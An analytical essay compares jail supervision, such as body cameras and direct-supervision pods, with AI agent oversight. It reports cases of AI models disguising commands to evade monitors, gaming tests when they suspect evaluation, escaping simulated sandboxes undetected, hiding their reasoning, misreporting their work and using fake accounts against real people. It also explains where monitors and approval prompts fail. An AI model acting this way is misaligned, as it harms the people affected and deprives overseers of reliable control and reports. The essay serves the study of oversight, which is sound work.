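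Even so, using the monitor to cover every session takes relatively little staff time. A person who questioned the agent for two minutes after each of the 100,000 sessions would spend more than 3,300 hours, about 37 times as long as reviewing the flags at the middle threshold. Questioning would be worth that time only if it found many faults that the monitor misses. Otherwise, the company would have to save it for the sessions that matter most.

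### Five months of monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors its employees' coding agents with a powerful OpenAI model that reads everything each agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. The monitor has flagged agents that disguised commands to get around monitoring, and agents that called other copies of themselves to bypass a restriction.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitoring system covered tens of millions of coding sessions in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. Many came from OpenAI's own testers, who were trying to provoke bad behavior. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as an agent coherently pursuing a hidden plan.

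If the total was 20 million sessions, one in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. The middle threshold in the table would have produced about 200,000 false alarms on the same traffic. OpenAI's monitor must therefore be much more accurate than the invented one, or much stricter about what counts as a moderate alert. We can't tell which from the number of alerts, and a very strict monitor could be missing a lot.

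According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and also found incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The employees were working with these agents, while the monitor only read the records. This is the closest thing to a field comparison of interaction and instrumentation, and this evidence favors instrumentation.

How strongly the result favors instrumentation depends partly on how many incidents employees reported. If they reported five and the monitor caught all five, its true detection rate could be as low as 55 percent. If they reported 50 and it caught them all, the rate is probably at least 94 percent. Both figures apply only to the kind of problem that users notice. The employees were also busy with their own work, and few would have questioned an agent as an auditor does, so the result shows that a monitor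 does better than ordinary users, not better than careful questioning. Some employees may also have noticed one of the additional incidents and not bothered to report it.

The system checked actions after the agents had taken them, so even a correct flag came too late to prevent the action. The monitor may also share some of the agents' blind spots, because the same company trained both in similar ways. OpenAI also runs other monitors, including older models, which should help if the older models fail on different sessions.

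### Searching a model for something hidden

Auditing games are better controlled. Researchers give a model a secret tendency, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was graded, and to conceal that aim. Four human teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model, and three found the hidden aim (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Four teams are too few to show much about which kind of access made the difference. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, exchanging text with the models was not enough to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

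People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by using an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. At first many of the targets admitted the behavior when asked. This supports questioning, at least for models that have no reason to hide anything. The researchers then trained the targets not to confess.

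The investigator could chat with the target in every run and had one extra tool in most runs. It ended each run by listing ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target and tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs in which it found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
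| Bulk text completion | 58.0% |
| Bulk sampling of the user's side | 53.2% |
| Bulk prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Internal adjustment to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three bulk tools prompt the target model in unusual ways. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes what the user might say next. With a prefilled answer, the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply and the target continues it. A helper model generates many varied prompts of each kind and returns all the results. When the investigator had to write the prompts for these tools itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Most of the benefit therefore came from the number and variety of the prompts.

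The user-sampling tool, which has the target model write the user's side of a conversation, has no equivalent for inmates and only partly resembles ordinary questioning. It was the best way to detect one model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed this, because the investigator had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. With the tool, the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated people from different companies. The investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the target.

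Tools that read or change a model's internal activity did worse than the bulk prompts, but some helped with particular targets. One target was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of this target, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can label. The tool showed patterns related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. Two of the bulk-prompt tools did even better on this target, each succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

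Extra information can also make an investigator worse at finding some behaviors. When it had records of automated test conversations, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and many of its questions pursued ideas from the records. It found the tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but it found a concern for animal welfare in 37, compared with 60. Because the two methods were good at finding different behaviors, a company would do better to run them separately and combine the findings than to give one investigator both.

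The investigator averaged only 22.2 percent success on the hardest targets, which had learned their behavior from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. No tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the internal tools slightly lowered success on average. A company does not know whether a problem in its own model would resemble the easy targets or the hard ones.

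These percentages aren't comparable to monitors' detection rates, because every target had something to find and the investigator had that information and ten guesses. An auditor of a real product may be looking for a fault that isn't there, and AuditBench does not measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a model that has none. The investigator was also a fairly small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable ones may make better use of the same tools.

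AuditBench also leaves out logs of agents' work, the kind of record a company has most of. One of the 14 behaviors was writing code that passes only the visible tests and presenting it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder picked up patterns related to programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behavior. An auditor limited to conversation would have to think of giving the model an impossible programming task. A monitor that reads real coding sessions would receive any suspicious code the agent wrote, though it would still have to recognize it.

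## How being watched changes behaviour and disclosure

Jail inmates and officers often act differently when they know someone is watching, and some recent AI models act differently when a task looks like a test to them. Supervision can therefore change the behavior it is supposed to measure. The models in AuditBench, by contrast, had the same hidden habits whether or not an investigator was questioning them.

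Observation can deter misconduct or displace it to places where the supervisor doesn't look. People who would have talked in private may also keep quiet near a recorder. Suppose coding agents cheat in 100 of 10,000 runs and a monitor catches 80 of them. After the company tells the agents about the monitor, cheating falls to 60 runs, but in 40 of those it takes a form the monitor can't recognize. The monitor catches 16 of the other 20. Flags have fallen by 80 percent and cheating by 40 percent, but undetected cases have risen from 20 to 44.

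### Body-worn cameras in Loudoun County

The best jail evidence on deterrence comes from a year-long trial at the Adult Detention Center in Loudoun County, Virginia, which held 222 people on an average day. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Impact of Body-Worn Cameras* (Cunningham, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which began in November 2020. Deputies wore chest-mounted cameras in some units and not in others. The jail already had fixed cameras, but these recorded no sound.

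The trial counted "response to resistance" events, in which a resident resisted deputies in any way, from passive refusal to assault. The jail had started using this category a month earlier. Before that, it recorded only uses of force, which averaged about three a month. The broader category averaged between eight and nine.

The jail has 12 units, eight for housing and one each for medical, hallways, intake and transport. Before each month began, the researchers drew six units at random, and deputies in those six wore cameras on both shifts for the whole month. They used a monthly draw because the units differ so much in size and security level that no fixed division into two groups would have been fair. Covering both shifts also stopped residents from delaying misconduct until a shift without cameras. Over the year, there were 72 unit-months with cameras and 72 without, and every unit almost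 certainly spent time in both groups. White, Peterson and colleagues, in *Deploying Body-Worn Cameras in a Jail Setting*, report that the jail followed the draw closely, with errors on 131 of 4,368 unit-days, or 3 percent.

| Measure | With body-worn cameras | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Response-to-resistance events in the year | 35 | 62 |
| Events per unit per month, adjusted | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Events with active resistance, per unit per month, adjusted | 0.34 | 0.71 |
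| Resident injuries per unit per month, adjusted | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Staff cost of investigating one event | $1,959 | $536 |

The main analysis is in a companion paper, Lawrence, Peterson and colleagues' *Effects of Correctional Body-Worn Cameras on Responses to Resistance* (2024). It estimates 40 percent fewer recorded events with cameras, after adjusting for each unit's security level, the sex of its residents and how many months it had already had cameras. The rough 95 percent range is 8 to 61 percent, so the cameras probably reduced recorded events, but by an uncertain amount.

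Random assignment makes this trial much better evidence of cause than the comparisons between whole jails. Neither a calmer group of residents nor a better building can explain the gap, because the same units switched repeatedly between the treatment and control groups. However, the trial measured recorded events, and the cameras may have affected what deputies recorded.

Each event with cameras took two hours of every responding deputy's time, compared with about 40 minutes without them. A deputy who knows this has a reason to let a mild refusal pass without a report. Active resistance fell by about half, while aggressive resistance, which is harder to leave out of the record, did not. We would expect this pattern if cameras calmed mild confrontations or if deputies stopped reporting some of them. But a deputy who has recorded a struggle on video takes a risk by not reporting it. The fall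 in injuries, from 13 to 5, makes a real improvement more likely, although the jail took its injury figures from the same event records.

Displacement could also have inflated the result. If the cameras had prevented nothing and only moved 13 or 14 events from units with cameras to units without, the counts would still have been 35 and 62. Residents couldn't choose their housing units, and more than 80 percent stayed for less than two weeks, so few could wait for the cameras to be reassigned. But they passed through hallways and intake, which could have cameras when their housing unit didn't, or the reverse. Some displacement was possible, though it seems unlikely to account for most of the gap.

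It is also unclear whose behavior changed. In video of 13 randomly chosen events, the researchers never noticed a deputy announcing the camera or a resident acknowledging it. That might mean the cameras mainly affected deputies, whose use of physical force fell by more than a third. But the sample contains only events that happened despite the cameras, so it would miss residents who noticed a camera and calmed down.

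The jail result may not apply elsewhere. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) covered 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and found that the cameras had very small, statistically insignificant effects on use of force and complaints. Street policing differs from jail work, but the Washington trial was far larger than the jail trial, which covered 97 events in a single jail.

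The extra evidence made each investigation more expensive, mostly because the second lieutenant who reviewed the footage worked ten hours of overtime. Units with cameras had fewer events to investigate, but their investigations still cost the jail about $35,000 more in staff time. Including equipment and training, the first-year cost was $158,647, or about $5,900 for each event that the researchers think the cameras prevented.

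### What residents stopped telling deputies

The same cameras may have led residents to tell deputies less. In *Comparing the Uses and Benefits of Stationary Cameras Versus Body-Worn Cameras* (Cunningham, Peterson and colleagues, 2023), deputies said that residents became less willing to share information in private once they knew the cameras could record sound, even when the cameras were not recording. Deputies thought this made it harder to build relationships.

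Surveys of the deputies are consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating of relations with residents was 3.69 before the trial, 3.31 about halfway through and 3.44 a month after it ended. However, unlike the finding on events, which is supported by a random draw, this is a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Deputies in every unit answered the same survey, the pandemic was disrupting the jail, and the number of respondents fell from 117 in the first survey to 84 and 87 in the later two.

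The interviews are also weak evidence. The team interviewed 20 jail staff, all supervisors or commanders, and held a focus group with three deputies from a special unit that already had cameras. Only 13 residents completed an online survey, and nobody released from the jail came forward for an interview, so the claim that residents stopped talking to staff comes almost entirely from staff.

The deputies' claim is still plausible. A resident who wants to warn a deputy about a planned fight has reason to worry about who will hear the recording, and the deputy's promise that the camera is off may not reassure him. If the deputies were right, the jail got a better record of confrontations but fewer of the warnings that might have prevented them. Nobody counted those warnings, so we can't tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

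### Models that suspect a test

The closest AI parallel to a visible camera is evaluation awareness. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let supervisors monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that in 96 percent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

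Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than the company's other recent models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

A model can consider the possibility of a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect on behavior by having an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during automated audits and an AI judge score whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts passed the threshold, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether those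 choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

Models from more than one company suspect that they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. But Forkast reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have written about its suspicions less often, and a count of written remarks can't distinguish the two.

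### Does suspicion make models behave better?

Some evidence suggests that models behave worse in tests than in real use, although the obvious worry is the reverse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was about substantially raised its success rate if the stated objective was correct and substantially lowered it if the objective was wrong.

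This makes sense if a model tries to do well at whatever it thinks the test measures. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of coding skill may treat a warning as an obstacle to get past. The same agent might heed the warning in a customer's files, where it has no reason to think getting past it earns points.

A small experiment on a newer model gave a more worrying result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with stronger safeguards against misuse. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with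 it.

These results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. They conflict less with Hsu and Arnesen's findings than they first seem to, because a line that mentions agent behavior gives the model a good hint about what the test measures. Fable 5.2 was also probably not among Hsu and Arnesen's six models, since it came out six days after they published.

Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of peralice's planted tasks, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with a flaw in its scoring. This looks like displacement, since the model avoided recognizable traps but still exploited weaknesses that nobody had planted. A company that tested only with planted faults would have overestimated the improvement.

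Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model more dangerous. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code, XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications did not hold up. A model may behave worse when it wrongly thinks its victims are fictional. This differs from jail, where an inmate who mistakenly believes a camera is on will probably behave better than usual.

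### Why this weakens tests and visible monitors

Suppose an agent cheats in 2 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs but only 30 percent of real work, the rates are:

test: 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% = 2.7%

real work: 0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 20% = 14.6%

The test underestimates the problem by a factor of more than five, and running it 10,000 times would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error. The testers could look separately at the 4 percent of runs in which the model showed no sign of suspicion, but those runs may involve unusual scenarios, and in some of them the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

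Conversational tests are especially easy for an agent to recognise, because a string of probing questions about rule-breaking doesn't look much like ordinary work. Even correct answers can fail to predict what the agent will do. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An interviewer would have concluded that the model understood the danger and might well have judged it safe.

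For the same reason, a better test result may not mean a better model. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weak test environment in 39 percent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Either better training or better recognition of the test could explain the fall. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in their reruns of the July incident.

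One remedy is to make the test resemble real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes having the new model continue real conversations, with identifying details removed. This removes many of the clues that the model is being tested. The method would probably work less well for an agent that can check whether the files and websites around it are real.

A visible monitor raises the same problem during real work. An agent that knows about the monitor may misbehave less, which is useful, but the monitor's record then shows only how the agent acts when it expects to be monitored. A company could measure the effect by copying Loudoun County's design. It would tell a random half of its agents about the monitor, monitor all of them, and have auditors examine a sample of runs from both halves in detail. The jail had no body-camera footage from its control units,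 but the company would have full records for both groups. It could then check whether fewer flags meant less cheating or cheating that was harder to recognize.

### Pressure on written reasoning

According to Ifeng, OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was reading. The residents in Loudoun County reportedly reacted similarly to recorded conversations.

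Punishing a model for what its reasoning reveals could make this worse. Suppose a developer lowers the model's training score whenever its reasoning mentions weakening a test. The model can avoid the penalty by leaving the test alone or by weakening it without mentioning it, and the second option may earn a higher score on the task. So this kind of training can remove the evidence of misconduct without stopping it.

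Reasoning can become less informative even if nobody penalizes it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well a model solves problems without writing out its steps and how well it can control what it writes. Both abilities bear on how much a monitor can learn. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at solving problems without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, can improve a model's control over what it writes, and so can training on other models' text. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

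AISI's tests found large changes in both abilities. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had previously tested got beyond problems of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the researchers gave explicit instructions, the tests show what models can do rather than how often they do it in real use.

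AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor read only their actions. One was a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about 16 percent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

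An agent's reasoning is still useful to a monitor. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the company's monitoring, but their reasoning stayed transparent when they did. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Developers who want to keep learning from agents' reasoning have a good reason not to train against it, even when it contains something alarming.

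### Admitting a violation

Supervisors can learn of problems from the people they supervise. On Rikers Island, other detainees told an officer that Aramis Furse was making strange noises. Inmates who pass on such news mostly risk trouble with other inmates, who may see them at the officer's desk. In a direct-supervision pod, an inmate who admits breaking a rule risks losing privileges, because the officer who hears the admission can also take them away.

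If inmates think only about penalties, an admission pays when:

cost of admitting < chance of discovery × cost of discovery

Suppose the penalty for hiding a contraband phone is 20 days without privileges and the chance of discovery is 30 percent. An inmate who stays silent loses six days of privileges on average, and so has no reason to confess unless the penalty for confessing is shorter. The jail could forgive everyone who confesses, but then inmates could keep a phone until a search seemed likely and hand it in without being punished. It could instead let inmates talk to somebody who has no power to punish them, such as a nurse or an outside inspector. That would help only if they believed the conversation was private.

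A developer training a model can separate admission from punishment more cleanly than an officer can, because an officer can't ignore a confession when deciding on a penalty. After each task, the model writes a report on any instructions it broke. The developer scores the task without looking at the report, and scores the report only for accuracy. In the invoicing example, the agent would lose points if the grader noticed that it had weakened the test, but it would never lose more for admitting it.

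Rewarding a model for accurately reporting its own violations is difficult because somebody has to know whether the report is accurate. Suppose the grader recognizes a fraction *p* of violations and gives a point whenever the model's report matches the grader's finding. A model that broke a rule earns *p* points on average for admitting it and 1 − *p* for denying it, so admitting scores higher only if the grader recognizes more than half of the violations. With a grader that recognizes 30 percent, training would teach the model to deny. An admission can help the grader, though, since a report that names the file the model edited is easy to check. A developer can also train on tasks with planted violations, where the right answer is known in advance.

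To judge the result, a company would need to know how often the model admits real violations and how often it falsely confesses after a clean run. The evidence on current models is mixed and doesn't include those rates. Many of AuditBench's models confessed until the researchers trained them not to. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its code so convincingly that peralice at first thought the graders had made a mistake. A company that relies on an agent's reports should therefore keep checking some runs in which the agent reports nothing wrong.

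## From noticing a problem to stopping it

A confession or an alert prevents harm only if someone with authority acts on it in time. Escalation, the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it, is short in a direct-supervision pod and longer in a unit that officers watch from a booth. Delay matters even more with AI agents because they can do a great deal in a minute.

### Who can act alone

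In the pod, one officer can take most of the steps alone, from a warning to the loss of privileges, and can have an inmate removed if he still won't obey. Farbstein and Wener point out that inmates can win back lost privileges, so a man who has just lost them still has a reason to behave. The officer needs help mainly with fights that one person can't break up. Some officers told interviewers in 1988 that they worried about working without backup.

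A booth officer has to call a response team for anything physical. Officers at Roanoke felt safe in their control booths and did not want to enter the pods unless the inmates were in lock-down. Their reluctance probably added to the delay in responding. At the two New Jersey prisons, officers and inmates said inmates were in some danger while the touring officer was in the other living unit.

At every type of institution, people most often blamed tension and fights on shortages, especially of telephones. An officer standing near the telephones can decide in seconds whose turn it is, which may be the kind of early step direct-supervision officers meant by prevention. An officer in a booth may see the same queue but not hear the argument, and learn of it only when a fight starts.

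### Under a minute, or three to five

Inmates at the direct-supervision institutions thought officers took less than a minute to respond to a fight or emergency. Inmates at the indirect-supervision ones estimated three to five minutes, which they considered too slow. These estimates come from questionnaires, and Farbstein and Wener did not time any responses.

Officers reported a smaller difference between the jails than inmates did in how long it took to stop a fight. On a scale from 1 to 5, where lower scores apparently mean a faster response, inmates' ratings averaged 2.78 at the two direct-supervision jails and 4.03 at Roanoke, while officers' ratings averaged 1.98 and 2.52. For emergencies in general, officers at Roanoke rated the response slightly faster (2.00) than officers did at Contra Costa (2.13) or Pima (2.29).

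Inmates and officers may have measured the response time from different moments. An inmate counts from the first punch, but an officer who is out of earshot can count only from hearing about the fight. If so, part of the three to five minutes was a delay in noticing, and a faster response team would not have shortened that part.

The team also asked inmates how often officers and inmates fought, which is a rough measure of the use of force. In the direct-supervision prisons, 66 percent chose the lowest rating, compared with 51 percent at the two New Jersey prisons. Among the jails, though, inmates at Roanoke reported the fewest fights with officers, perhaps because officers there were rarely in the same room as the inmates.

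### Thirty actions in five minutes

An agent that acts every 10 seconds takes 6 actions in one minute and 18 to 30 in three to five minutes. Some of those actions may be impossible to undo. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified 0.8 percent of almost a million actions by customers' agents as irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). If every action independently carries that chance, the risk of at least one irreversible action grows quickly the longer it takes to stop the agent.

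| Delay before someone stops the agent | Actions taken | Chance of at least one irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 5% |
| 3 minutes | 18 | 13% |
| 5 minutes | 30 | 21% |
| 40 minutes | 240 | 85% |

The last row uses the length of time the developer in the invoicing example was away. The actual risk depends on the agent's job. An agent that answers customers' emails takes irreversible actions all day, most of them harmless, while one that edits files under version control may go a week without taking one.

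For reversible actions, a slow response mostly means more to clean up. The developer can restore the weakened test from the version history in a minute, though any later work that relied on it also needs checking. For irreversible actions, a later response can only limit further damage, so a check has to come before the action. Many actions can be reversed only for a limited time. Once the company has installed the faulty program and sent out wrong invoices, restoring the test doesn't recall the invoices.

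Checking an action in advance is worthwhile when:

chance of harm × cost of harm × share of harmful actions the reviewer stops > cost of the check

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer stops half of the harmful ones, and each check costs 50 cents of the reviewer's time. If a harmful action deletes a scratch file that takes $20 of work to recreate, a check prevents an average loss of one cent. If it deletes the only copy of a customer database worth $100,000, a check prevents an average loss of $50. A company that requires the same approval for both wastes its reviewers' time on the scratch files.

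### Ways to stop an agent

| Means | When it takes effect | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Before an action | The user | Users approve out of habit |
| Interruption | During the work | The user | Someone has to be watching |
| Automatic blocking | Before an action | A program | Misses some harm and blocks some legitimate work |
| Pause for review | Before a chosen step | A user or second reviewer | Work stops until the reviewer is free |
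| Later investigation | After the work | Managers or security staff | Too late for irreversible actions |

A company can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

A monitor that can only alert people, like the officer in the booth, has to wait for someone else to step in. If a security analyst takes 10 minutes to open the alert, an agent that acts every 10 seconds will take 60 more actions in that time. The company can cut the delay to seconds by letting the monitor suspend the agent before calling the analyst. Each false alarm then halts somebody's work, so this suits actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

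### Approving 97 percent of prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these prompts. They rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, so they did push back on the overall approach.

A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most commands are safe. If 1 prompt in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 percent of prompts and someone who never reads them approves 100 percent, so the approval rate is almost useless for measuring how well people supervise.

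To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers caught six that it missed, so in this test, adding human approval to the automatic check would have raised the detection rate only to 89.6 percent.

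The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their employer's database. Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are unusual, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

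People may also become less thorough over weeks and months. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, in which the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points over time and comments fell by 22 percent. Some of this change could be a reasonable response to better code.

Auto mode at first missed 12 percent of the malicious attacks in a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and missed 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of an earlier version, used tasks where it was unclear how much the user had authorized. It found a miss rate well above the 17 percent that Anthropic had reported for real traffic, particularly because the system did not monitor some file edits. The invoicing agent's misconduct was a file edit. Even a check that examined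 the edit might have allowed it, because weakening a test is reversible and doesn't look destructive.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Some of the most doubtful cases therefore go to a human, the reviewer that did worse in the experiment. A prompt that appears after a long stretch without any may get more attention than the fifty-first in a row, but the experiment did not test this. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

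### What experienced users do differently

Users approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. However, experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between Claude Code starting and stopping.)

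Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. That would make them more like the officer in the pod, who doesn't authorize each move an inmate makes but can step in at any time. This may be right, but other explanations are possible. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have worked differently from the start, and they may attempt harder tasks. Interruptions per turn can also rise because the turns are longer. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as beginners' turns, interrupting 9 percent of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than the beginners' 5 percent.

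The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, which left little time to interrupt. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. In *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic reports that auto mode has since let Claude work nine times longer between interruptions than the previous default did. Users save time, but have fewer chances to notice something the automatic check missed.

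The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of its stops, it was offering a choice between approaches, and in only 11 percent was it seeking approval or confirmation before an action. Most of these questions help the user get the right result, and we can't tell from their number whether the agent stops when it is about to do damage.

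### When to ask and when to step in

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses game theory to study this. At each step, the agent either acts ("play") or defers ("ask"), and the human simultaneously chooses to leave it alone ("trust") or check it ("oversee"). If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the agent's original action goes ahead.

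The main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting in some situation, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the players' interests are linked through a shared quantity called the potential: whenever one player changes strategy alone, that player's expected long-run reward changes by exactly as much as the potential does. The second, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

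The human's expected reward is the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's strategy. Suppose the agent gains 3 points by acting instead of asking. The potential then rises by 3, and the ask-burden assumption ensures that the remainder doesn't fall, so the human also gains at least 3. Under these assumptions, the agent can't benefit from more independence at the human's expense.

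The result depends mostly on the assumption of linked interests, which is what we would most want to establish about a real agent. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker version. If the two players' expected rewards never differ by more than δ, the human is sure to gain from the switch only if the agent gains more than 2δ.

Giving both players the same reward satisfies both assumptions, and Overman and Bayati did this in a simulation. They trained an agent to cross a 15-by-15 grid, then declared a random quarter of the open squares forbidden without retraining it. Both players lost 50 points when the agent entered a forbidden square, 0.1 when it asked and 0.05 when the human oversaw it. The simulated human could recognize forbidden squares but not the best route, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. After 10,000 rounds of learning, violations had fallen to zero. The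 agent asked and the human oversaw it near forbidden squares, while elsewhere the agent mostly acted and the human mostly trusted it. The agent still reached its goal, but by a longer route.

With these values, and ignoring later effects, a question is worth asking when the chance of a violation exceeds 0.3 percent (0.15 divided by 50), provided the human always prevents the violation. If the human caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold would rise to about 2.2 percent, so the agent would have reason to ask less often.

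The same rewards allow a bad outcome, which the simulation avoided. If the human always trusts, asking subtracts 0.1 points and prevents nothing, so the agent does best by never asking. If the agent never asks, overseeing subtracts 0.05 points and also prevents nothing. Neither can do better by changing alone, so both could settle into letting every violation through. Overman and Bayati prove that the best joint strategy is safe, but their learning method is guaranteed only to reach some stable pair of strategies. A user who approves nearly every prompt acts much like the human who always trusts, and an agent that learned from that user might well stop asking.

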